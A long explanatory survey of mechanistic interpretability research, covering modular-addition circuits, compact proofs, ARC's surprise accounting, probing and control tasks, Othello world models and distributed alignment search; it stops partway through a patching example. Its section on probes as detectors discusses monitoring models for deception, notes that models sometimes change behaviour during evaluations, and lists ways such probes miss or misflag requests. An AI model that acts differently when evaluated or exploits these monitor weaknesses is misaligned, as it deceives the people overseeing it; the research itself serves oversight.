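A slightly different network can add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both networks solved the task with p = 59 and placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary one used the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock, while the other used a method they call the pizza.

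The clock has to multiply cosines and sines together, which attention makes possible. The pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' places on the circle. This midpoint is

cos(πk(a−b)/p) × (cos(πk(a+b)/p), sin(πk(a+b)/p)),

so its direction from the centre depends on a+b, up to a flip, and its distance from the centre depends on a−b. The rest needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The score for c comes out as the clock's score multiplied by |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|.

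This extra factor makes it possible to tell the two methods apart. With p = 7 and k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair of inputs. The pizza gives it 1.00 for 4+4, 0.90 for 0+1, 0.62 for 3+5 and 0.22 for 2+6, although all four sums leave remainder 1. Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the fixed-attention network at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Someone who had tested only the clock formula could have taken that 75 per cent as support for the wrong mechanism.

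As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched later. Some may have used a mixture of the two. Many used neither, since only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, passed the team's strict test for circles. The team did not explain how the rest worked.

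*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers these different circuits. Such a description applies to more networks but doesn't specify the details of any one of them. Researchers were still studying how training arrives at particular frequencies in 2026, when *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traced them to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which parts of the random starting weights that happen to be well placed come to dominate during training.

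### Two explanations of one network

A harder task led to an open disagreement. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to output their combination, ab. The order matters, unlike in addition.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained it with representation theory, which represents each member of a group by a matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for "ab, then undo c". The trace is largest when c = ab, because doing ab and then undoing it leaves the cards where they were. Modular addition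 is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

They had four kinds of evidence:

- Traces from just two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits.
- The input and output weights consisted almost entirely of entries from those two representations.
- After a change of coordinates, the team could read the product matrix off the neurons almost exactly.
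- Ablating the product matrix of the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while ablating the parts they considered noise did no harm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up and found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number. They noticed that before the ReLU, nearly every neuron takes only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A typical coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the card in position 1 to position 5.

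A neuron can test for that coset by checking whether its two inputs cancel. The first rearrangement moves the card at position 1 to some position m, and the second moves the card at some position n to position 5. Together they move the card from 1 to 5 exactly when m = n. The network can represent the five possible positions for n by the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and those for m by the same values with opposite signs. The neuron's two inputs then add up to zero only when the positions match. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing positions, identify any rearrangement of five cards.

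The evidence from Chughtai and colleagues had not ruled this out. For the main representation, the trace equals the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. A network that counts agreements therefore ranks the possible answers exactly as one that multiplies matrices would. Reading the product matrix off the neurons doesn't distinguish the two methods either, because the results of the 25 coset tests, written as a grid of zeros and ones, are that matrix in other coordinates. Ablating those directions would ruin both methods. Stander and colleagues similarly argue that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well, and say they could not reproduce the rest.

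They also ran new interventions on 128 networks. If the networks depend on cancellation, reversing the sign of both inputs should do no harm, while reversing only one should destroy accuracy. Accuracy was 100 per cent with both reversed and zero with one reversed. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, so that a neuron responds to any mismatch instead of half of them, made the loss far smaller, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

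### A third account, tested by proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found gaps in both explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, though this evidence had looked decisive until then. Chughtai and colleagues had never shown how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had said when a neuron's inputs cancel, but many sets of weights make them cancel in the right places, and some of these would also make them nearly cancel in the wrong places and give bad answers. Their account also left the output weights loosely specified and did not mention the bias, a constant added to each score. Wu and colleagues then applied the same interventions to a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence that an explanation was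 right, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

Their own account combines the two. The representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors. For the main representation, these vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. A complete circuit has a neuron for each pair of these points, 25 in all, and the weights of all 25 share one direction. This explains both the matrix entries that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the cosets that Stander and colleagues saw. It also explains why networks in the earlier data learned this representation much more often than another of the same dimension, which needs at least ten points and so 100 neurons.

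To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into compact proofs, a method that Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, had introduced. The aim is a computer program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a percentage that the network's true accuracy cannot be below. For the card task it works like this:

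1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as proved if the lead is larger than the possible difference. With a lead of 10 and a difference of at most 4, for example, the real network must also be right.

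If an explanation is wrong, the proof built on it may guarantee only a low accuracy, but that guarantee still holds. Running the network on every input would also prove its accuracy, without any explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it makes the proof shorter. The unified account shortens the proof by using symmetry, so one run of the idealised network is enough to complete step 2 for every input.

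Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Running a network on every input took an average of 2.2 seconds and gave its exact accuracy. The coset proof guaranteed only 0 per cent accuracy for every network. The proof from the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. The team examined the failures and found that many of these networks did deviate from the explanation. In some, the neurons did not share a direction, and in others certain pairs of points had no neuron. All 100 networks had passed the checks for the two earlier descriptions, so without the proofs there would have been no obvious reason to look for these deviations.

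A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. Wu and colleagues concede that their coset proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a formal one requires judgement. The coset account was partly right, despite its 0 per cent result.

### The price of a short proof

Gross and colleagues studied the trade-off between a proof's length and its tightness, meaning how close the accuracy it guarantees comes to the true accuracy. They trained 151 copies of a transformer with one attention head and no MLP, from different random weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the next one down, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the head copies whatever it attends to.

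They wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Four of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Also treat parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without a correction for numbers shared between parts | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

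The step from the first row to the second makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shorter proof uses the fact that, in this architecture, if the network is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers, it must be right on the original. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points, and the weakest strategies guaranteed almost nothing.

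The short proofs lose so much because of what the explanation leaves out. The part of the weights that controls attention is almost entirely one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. The rest is small and has no structure that anyone has described, so it looks like noise. Noise mostly cancels in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose 100 leftover terms each raise or lower the right answer's lead by 0.1. With random signs, they typically total around 1, so a lead of 3 is almost always safe. But the proof has to allow for all 100 lowering the lead, by a total of 10, so it fails. Worst cases also multiply when several matrices are multiplied together, and Gross and colleagues found that bounding each matrix separately gave an error estimate orders of magnitude too large.

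So a loose bound can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that nobody can show with a short proof that the noise is harmless. There is some evidence that the explanation matters too, since among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks whose attention weights came closer to the single pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together. But Gross and colleagues learned nothing qualitatively new about their model from the proofs, and the method needs a task with a precisely defined right answer, which most language model tasks don't have.

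### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, thinks proofs about large networks are unrealistic for this reason. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from June 2024, proposes estimating instead of proving. The estimate assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and it changes if someone points out more. Mathematicians reason like this when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it.

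ARC gives an example from image models in which an early curve-detecting neuron feeds a later one. A proof of how the later neuron behaves would have to rule out any third neuron that cancels the signal, while a heuristic explanation lets us assume no such neuron exists until someone finds one. On the largest-number task, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

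ARC proposes surprise accounting to stop people from inventing explanations freely when there is no proof. The method adds two quantities, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise in the explanation itself, or how many things about the network had to turn out a certain way. The second is how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations.

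| Explanation | Its own cost | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is TRUE three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last explanation is complete, because "X or not X" is always true. It takes 23 bits because someone has to check 23 matching features of the gates. Each adjustable part of an explanation adds bits to the total, so this measure penalizes capacity. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find its weights. That number is hard to measure, so in practice the standard is less exact than it looks in the table.

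### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, released as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large models completely. ARC has worked longest on a family of recurrent networks, which read numbers one at a time and update a small internal state. Their task is to give the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The 10-parameter version handles lists of two and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries, and ARC explained even the mistakes. The network's output follows a different linear rule in each of six regions of the input space. In four of them, it always picks the right number. In the other two, it compares the numbers using weights that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so it errs when the numbers are almost tied. The explanation takes about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly what training used. ARC believes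 it more or less fully understands the 32-parameter version, which is 98.5 per cent accurate on lists of three.

The 432-parameter version reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons compute. For example, one holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate. But the hand-built network has 22 neurons, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's neurons to any of them, so the trained network may do the task another way.

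ARC's challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, with as little error as random testing gives for the same amount of computing. Random testing is hard to match, since ten thousand random lists would give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, though it explains nothing. When ARC released the models, it said that it would count success on most of the larger ones as a major breakthrough, and that full understanding in the surprise-accounting sense would be harder still. By then it had shifted its focus from surprise accounting to matching random testing, and was looking for algorithms to produce such estimates without a person working through the neurons. ARC describes this approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but says it may not be interpretability.

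## Probes: classifiers trained on activations

Working through a large language model neuron by neuron, as ARC tried to do with its tiny networks, is not a realistic plan. A probe answers a much narrower question, such as whether a classifier can tell from a model's activations that a word is a noun. The researcher doesn't need to know how the model works, so the method suits models of any size. Building a probe takes three steps:

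1. Freeze the model's weights, run the model on labelled examples, and save the activation h at a chosen layer together with the label y.
2. Train a classifier g so that g(h) matches y as often as possible.
3. Measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen.

A linear probe multiplies h by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each label and picks the label with the highest score. An MLP probe first passes h through one or more layers of ReLU units. If h has 1,024 numbers and there are 45 possible labels, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights to fit, and an MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million.

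High accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model or the probe computed the label y. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares the model to a camera. Even if a network can be trained to label the objects in a camera's photographs, the camera hasn't learned to recognise them.

### A probe that computes the answer

Suppose a model's activation is a pair of switches (a, b), each 0 or 1, and a researcher wants to know whether the model represents the property "exactly one switch is on".

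| a | b | Exactly one on? | Linear probe: is a + b above 0.5? | Two-layer probe: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | No | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes (wrong) | 0 |

No linear probe can get more than three of the four cases right. A linear probe computes the score s(a, b) = ua + vb + c and outputs yes when the score is above zero. For any weights, s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) equals s(0, 0) + s(1, 1), because both sums equal u + v + 2c. To get all four cases right, a probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be zero or negative.

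The two-layer probe is right every time, although the model stored only the switch states. The probe computed the answer from them with two ReLU units. Using only linear probes prevents the mistake of attributing the probe's computation to the model here, but not in general. The linear rule in the table always determines correctly whether at least one switch is on, which the model never computed either.

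### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For comparison, they invented a control task with the same labels. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

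| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on real parts of speech. But the large MLP probe learned arbitrary labels almost as well, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on parts of speech is little evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably reduce memorisation, but cutting the hidden layer to 10 units did.

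Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe is more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily recognise individual words there and use them to guess the part of speech. Hewitt and Liang say that the selectivity result reopens the question of which layer is better but doesn't settle it.

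### How many bits a label costs

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that restraining the probe is a mistake. If the question is how much information an activation R contains about a label T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. A probe's average error in bits can never be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error, so every probe gives a lower bound on the information. The most accurate probe gives the tightest bound, however large it is.

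This argument has the awkward implication that a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about BERT. BERT almost certainly gives different activations for any two different sentences, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from its activations. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

Their measurements also show that this account is incomplete. In Turkish, a probe on BERT recovered 0.13 bits less information about parts of speech than a probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector and ignores context. BERT's activations cannot contain less information, because they also identify the word. Instead, the information was harder for the probe to extract from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define ease of extraction properly, and left that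 to others.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a definition. Imagine that Alice has the activations and labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so they build one together as they go:

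1. Alice sends the first block of labels without any help from a probe.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses it to encode the next, larger block, and they repeat until Bob has everything.

With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, encoding the first 100 takes 100 bits. If the probe has by then learned to give the right answer a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If it has only reached 0.6, they take 663, for a total of 763. A probe that needs many examples therefore has a large total even if it eventually becomes accurate. ARC's surprise accounting rests on a similar idea.

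Voita and Titov repeated the control task on ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without context. Accuracy was misleading because it was higher for random labels (96.3 per cent) than for real parts of speech (93.7 per cent), even though the random labels were much harder to learn, with a code length of 302,000 bits against 173,000. Accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, while code length was longer for them in all ten. They also compared ELMo with a copy whose upper layers had random weights. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracies on the first of these layers were close (97.8 per cent for ELMo and 95.7 per cent for the copy), but the code length was about 50 per cent longer for the copy.

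### Encoded and used

A short code shows that a property is easy to extract, but the model may not use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs where both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. In one type of network, a probe still recovered tense from new sentences with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent when the training sentences had varied in tense and 50 per cent for guessing.

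Most of this came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. Without them, accuracy fell to about 63 per cent in both cases. The researchers also trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene on the model. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new probes until the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label.

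Linear probes identified the starts of phrases with 85 per cent accuracy and the ends with 83 per cent. When this information was removed from the activations, word-prediction accuracy rose slightly from 94.0 per cent. Removing a coarse set of part-of-speech categories cut it from 94.1 to 61.9 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7 per cent. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much a property mattered for word prediction.

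The removal can destroy more than its target. For one grammatical property, the procedure deleted 738 directions from activations with only 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that random deletions did more harm than targeted ones in two of three cases, so the drop in performance in those cases was not evidence that BERT used the property.

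They then tried mean projection, which deletes one direction per label: the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. For fine-grained parts of speech, this meant deleting 45 directions instead of 765. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 65.4 per cent, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9. This supported the original conclusion about parts of speech with much better evidence than before. However, these methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so a model could still use a non-linear trace of the same property.

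### Black and white, or mine and yours

Interventions can also succeed when the researcher is wrong about how the model stores something. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on millions of games of Othello, a board game in which each player places discs of one colour and flips any opposing discs trapped between two of their own. The model received only lists of moves such as "D3, C5" and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty.

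Li and colleagues trained probes to identify the state of each square on an Othello board from the activations of a model that predicts moves. Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the 27 per cent error on a network with random weights. MLP probes got 1.7 per cent wrong, against 25 per cent on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". To test whether the model used this information, they changed its activations until the probe classified one square as holding a different disc. The model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method also worked for boards that could never arise in a legal game.

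The earlier Othello study used fresh test data, a random baseline and a causal test, which is more than most probing studies do, but it labelled the discs black or white. The model predicts moves for both players, and the rules treat the colours alike, so a disc's colour matters only in relation to whose turn it is. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. In their comparison, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels and only about 75 per cent with black and white.

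This is another case of the two-switch problem. An occupied square holds a black disc when exactly one of two statements is true: that the disc belongs to the player about to move, and that White is about to move. The model stored the first along a direction in its activations and can easily compute the second from the number of moves played. A linear probe cannot combine the two to classify the disc as black or white, but an MLP probe can, and probably did.

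With the new labels, the researchers could change a disc by adding a single vector at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, matching the earlier, much more complicated edit. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". The first study correctly concluded that the model tracks the board and uses it, but was wrong about the form of the representation, because an intervention guided by a flexible probe can succeed by relying on the probe's own translation.

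The board representation explains only part of how the model chooses moves. In the second half of the game, the model often reaches the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the full board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 case study of smaller Othello models, found that a one-layer version also had a linear board representation but did not use it to choose moves, while a four-layer version with one attention head per layer did.

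### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using human labels, which can mislead. They wrote two versions of each yes-or-no question, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and trained a probe on the activations from both. The training pushed the probe's probabilities for the two versions to add up to about 1, and kept them from both being about 0.5.

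Truth meets these conditions, but so does any other yes-or-no property of the question. Suppose some questions end with the word "banana". A probe could output 1 for the "yes" version and 0 for the "no" version when "banana" is there, and the reverse when it isn't. Its two probabilities would always add up to 1, and neither would be near 0.5. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind added "banana" or "shed" at random to questions about film reviews, and the probe often learned which word was present instead of whether the review was positive. Training can pick up any prominent feature that fits the conditions, so a person still has to find out which one the probe learned.

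### Probes as detectors

Some people use probes to detect harmful requests from users or deceptive answers from a model, rather than to explain the model's internals. A linear probe adds very little computation to a model that is already running. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) gives another reason to read activations, which is that models sometimes change their behaviour during evaluations, so their text alone may not reveal misbehaviour. The main difficulty is that a probe trained on one dataset may fail on another.

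Part of the problem is that "deception" covers many things. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) scored probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A single probe for every kind of deception improved AUC by only 0.032. Matching a probe to each kind improved it by 0.108, though the researchers did the matching after seeing the results. The choice of instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for that.

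Limiting a probe's input may also help. The persona study prompted models to play deceptive, sycophantic and harmless characters, and found the few directions along which the resulting activations differed most. Probes restricted to these directions generalised better across ten datasets than probes trained on the full activations. As in the control tasks, a probe with less freedom had fewer accidental patterns to pick up.

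*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families, then applied them unchanged to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each. AUC stayed about the same. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat a method that used only the words, but much of that advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts in that set that sounded harmful.

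The cut-off score for raising an alarm did not carry over between datasets either, which can happen even when AUC is high. Suppose harmless requests score 0.1 and 0.2 in one dataset and harmful ones score 0.6 and 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.4 separates them. In another dataset, the harmless requests score 0.5 and 0.6 and the harmful ones score 0.8 and 0.9. AUC is a perfect 1 in both, but a cut-off of 0.4 flags every request in the second dataset.

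A probe can be a useful detector without correctly describing the model's internals, because it needs only a correlation that holds for the inputs it is used on. The transferred probes kept working even though the direction associated with harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees in the newer models, so good accuracy does not show that a probe has found the direction the model uses. A probe that responds mainly to alarming vocabulary could still catch most harmful requests. Its users need to know what it responds to, because such a probe could miss a dangerous request in mild language or flag a crime novelist who asks how a character might hide a body.

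## Trained maps between a proposed algorithm and a model

A probe tests for one property at a time, but most explanations of a model involve several steps. Some researchers therefore write down a whole algorithm with named variables, then train a map that locates each variable in the model's activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

The theory behind the method is causal abstraction. An algorithm A is a causal abstraction of a network N if a change inside the network always has the same effect as the corresponding change in the algorithm. In symbols,

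τ(N(x, c)) = A(τ(x), τ(c))

for every input x and every change c, where τ translates the network's numbers into values of the algorithm's variables. This asks for more than matching outputs, so it rules out selection sort as an explanation of an insertion-sort program.

### Rotate, swap and score

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the main method, distributed alignment search. They illustrate the problem it solves with a tiny network that takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It computes

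h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b and h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b,

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores a in one variable and b in another, then checks that both are 1.

To test whether the neuron h₁ holds a, take a base input (0, 1) and a source input (1, 1). If the algorithm runs on the base but gets its value of a from the source, it outputs "true". Copying h₁ from the source into the network's run on the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so a wrong alignment can still score 94 per cent.

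The algorithm is right, but its variables don't line up with single neurons. The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the activation back gives two coordinates that equal a and b exactly, and swapping the coordinate for a works for every pair. In a larger network nobody knows the rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it:

1. A person writes the algorithm and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for each variable.
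2. For each pair of inputs, run the algorithm on the base with one variable set to its value on the source. The result is the target output.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R. Replace k coordinates of the base's rotated activation with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the target. The network's own weights stay fixed.
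5. After training, count how often the output matches the target. This fraction is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA.

Step 3 is activation patching restricted to a subspace. If P keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + R⁻¹PR(h_source − h_base).

A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used it on Alpaca, a language model.

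Geiger and colleagues tried the original method on a network that compares two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, the learned rotation reached an IIA of 100 per cent in the first layer, while the best search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent. Another algorithm, which stores the first object and does everything else in one step, also solves the task, but its IIA stayed near the 50 per cent expected from chance. This shows that the method can reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers. The scores are somewhat inflated because they were measured on the examples used to train the rotation and are the best of three runs.

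The method also reached 100 per cent IIA on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The variable was whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace they had found, which split it almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. BERT was storing the two words there, and could have worked out their relation later. The same check failed on the equality network (51 per cent), so that network seems to store the relation itself. A perfect IIA alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has computed a result or is only storing the information needed to compute it.

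### A map that fits any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for example, describes the method with any learnable function that can be inverted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem has five assumptions:

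- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all strings of text can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these requirements are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet the requirement that different inputs produce different activations, if one ignores rounding. The requirement about outputs can fail in models with large vocabularies, though this seems rare.

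A simplified version of the proof shows where the perfect score comes from. It numbers all the inputs and uses a map that turns the activation for input 3 into the code (3, 3), the activation for input 5 into (5, 5), and so on. The left coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable, and the right one is a spare. Either coordinate identifies the input, so it also determines the variable's value. Copying the left coordinate from input 5 into input 3 gives (5, 3), a code that no real input produces, so the map may translate it back into any unused activation. If the algorithm's output after this swap should be "Mary", the map can send (5, 3) to an unused activation that makes the network output "Mary". Such an activation is always available because there are uncountably many activations that lead to "Mary" and only countably many inputs.

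The map works as a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, so it doesn't matter how the network computes anything. The network has to solve the task only because some runs don't include a swap. In those runs, the map and its inverse cancel out, leaving the network's own answer.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps by training some. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network and applied it to the middle layer of open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, and the algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary) or ABAB. On test prompts, the maps reached 100 per cent IIA for models of every size with random weights, even though such models cannot do the task.

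The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage, including before training. On the equality task, rotations worked well in the first layer and badly in the third, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. The non-linear map removed this difference, and it also scored over 80 per cent on a random network.

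Some matches still failed in practice. The score for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50 per cent even with the non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map being too small. If so, the low score is not evidence against the algorithm. Researchers had the same argument about the capacity of probes and never settled it. The non-linear representation dilemma is that a rotation may miss variables that the model stores in a curved or tangled form, but a map flexible enough to find them may also find variables that the model doesn't store.

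### A direction the model doesn't use

Rotations can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The unit h₂ is dormant: it could change the output but always stays at 0. Only h₃ carries the signal. Here is what happens when someone patches from a run on 5 into a run on 1:

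| Patched direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

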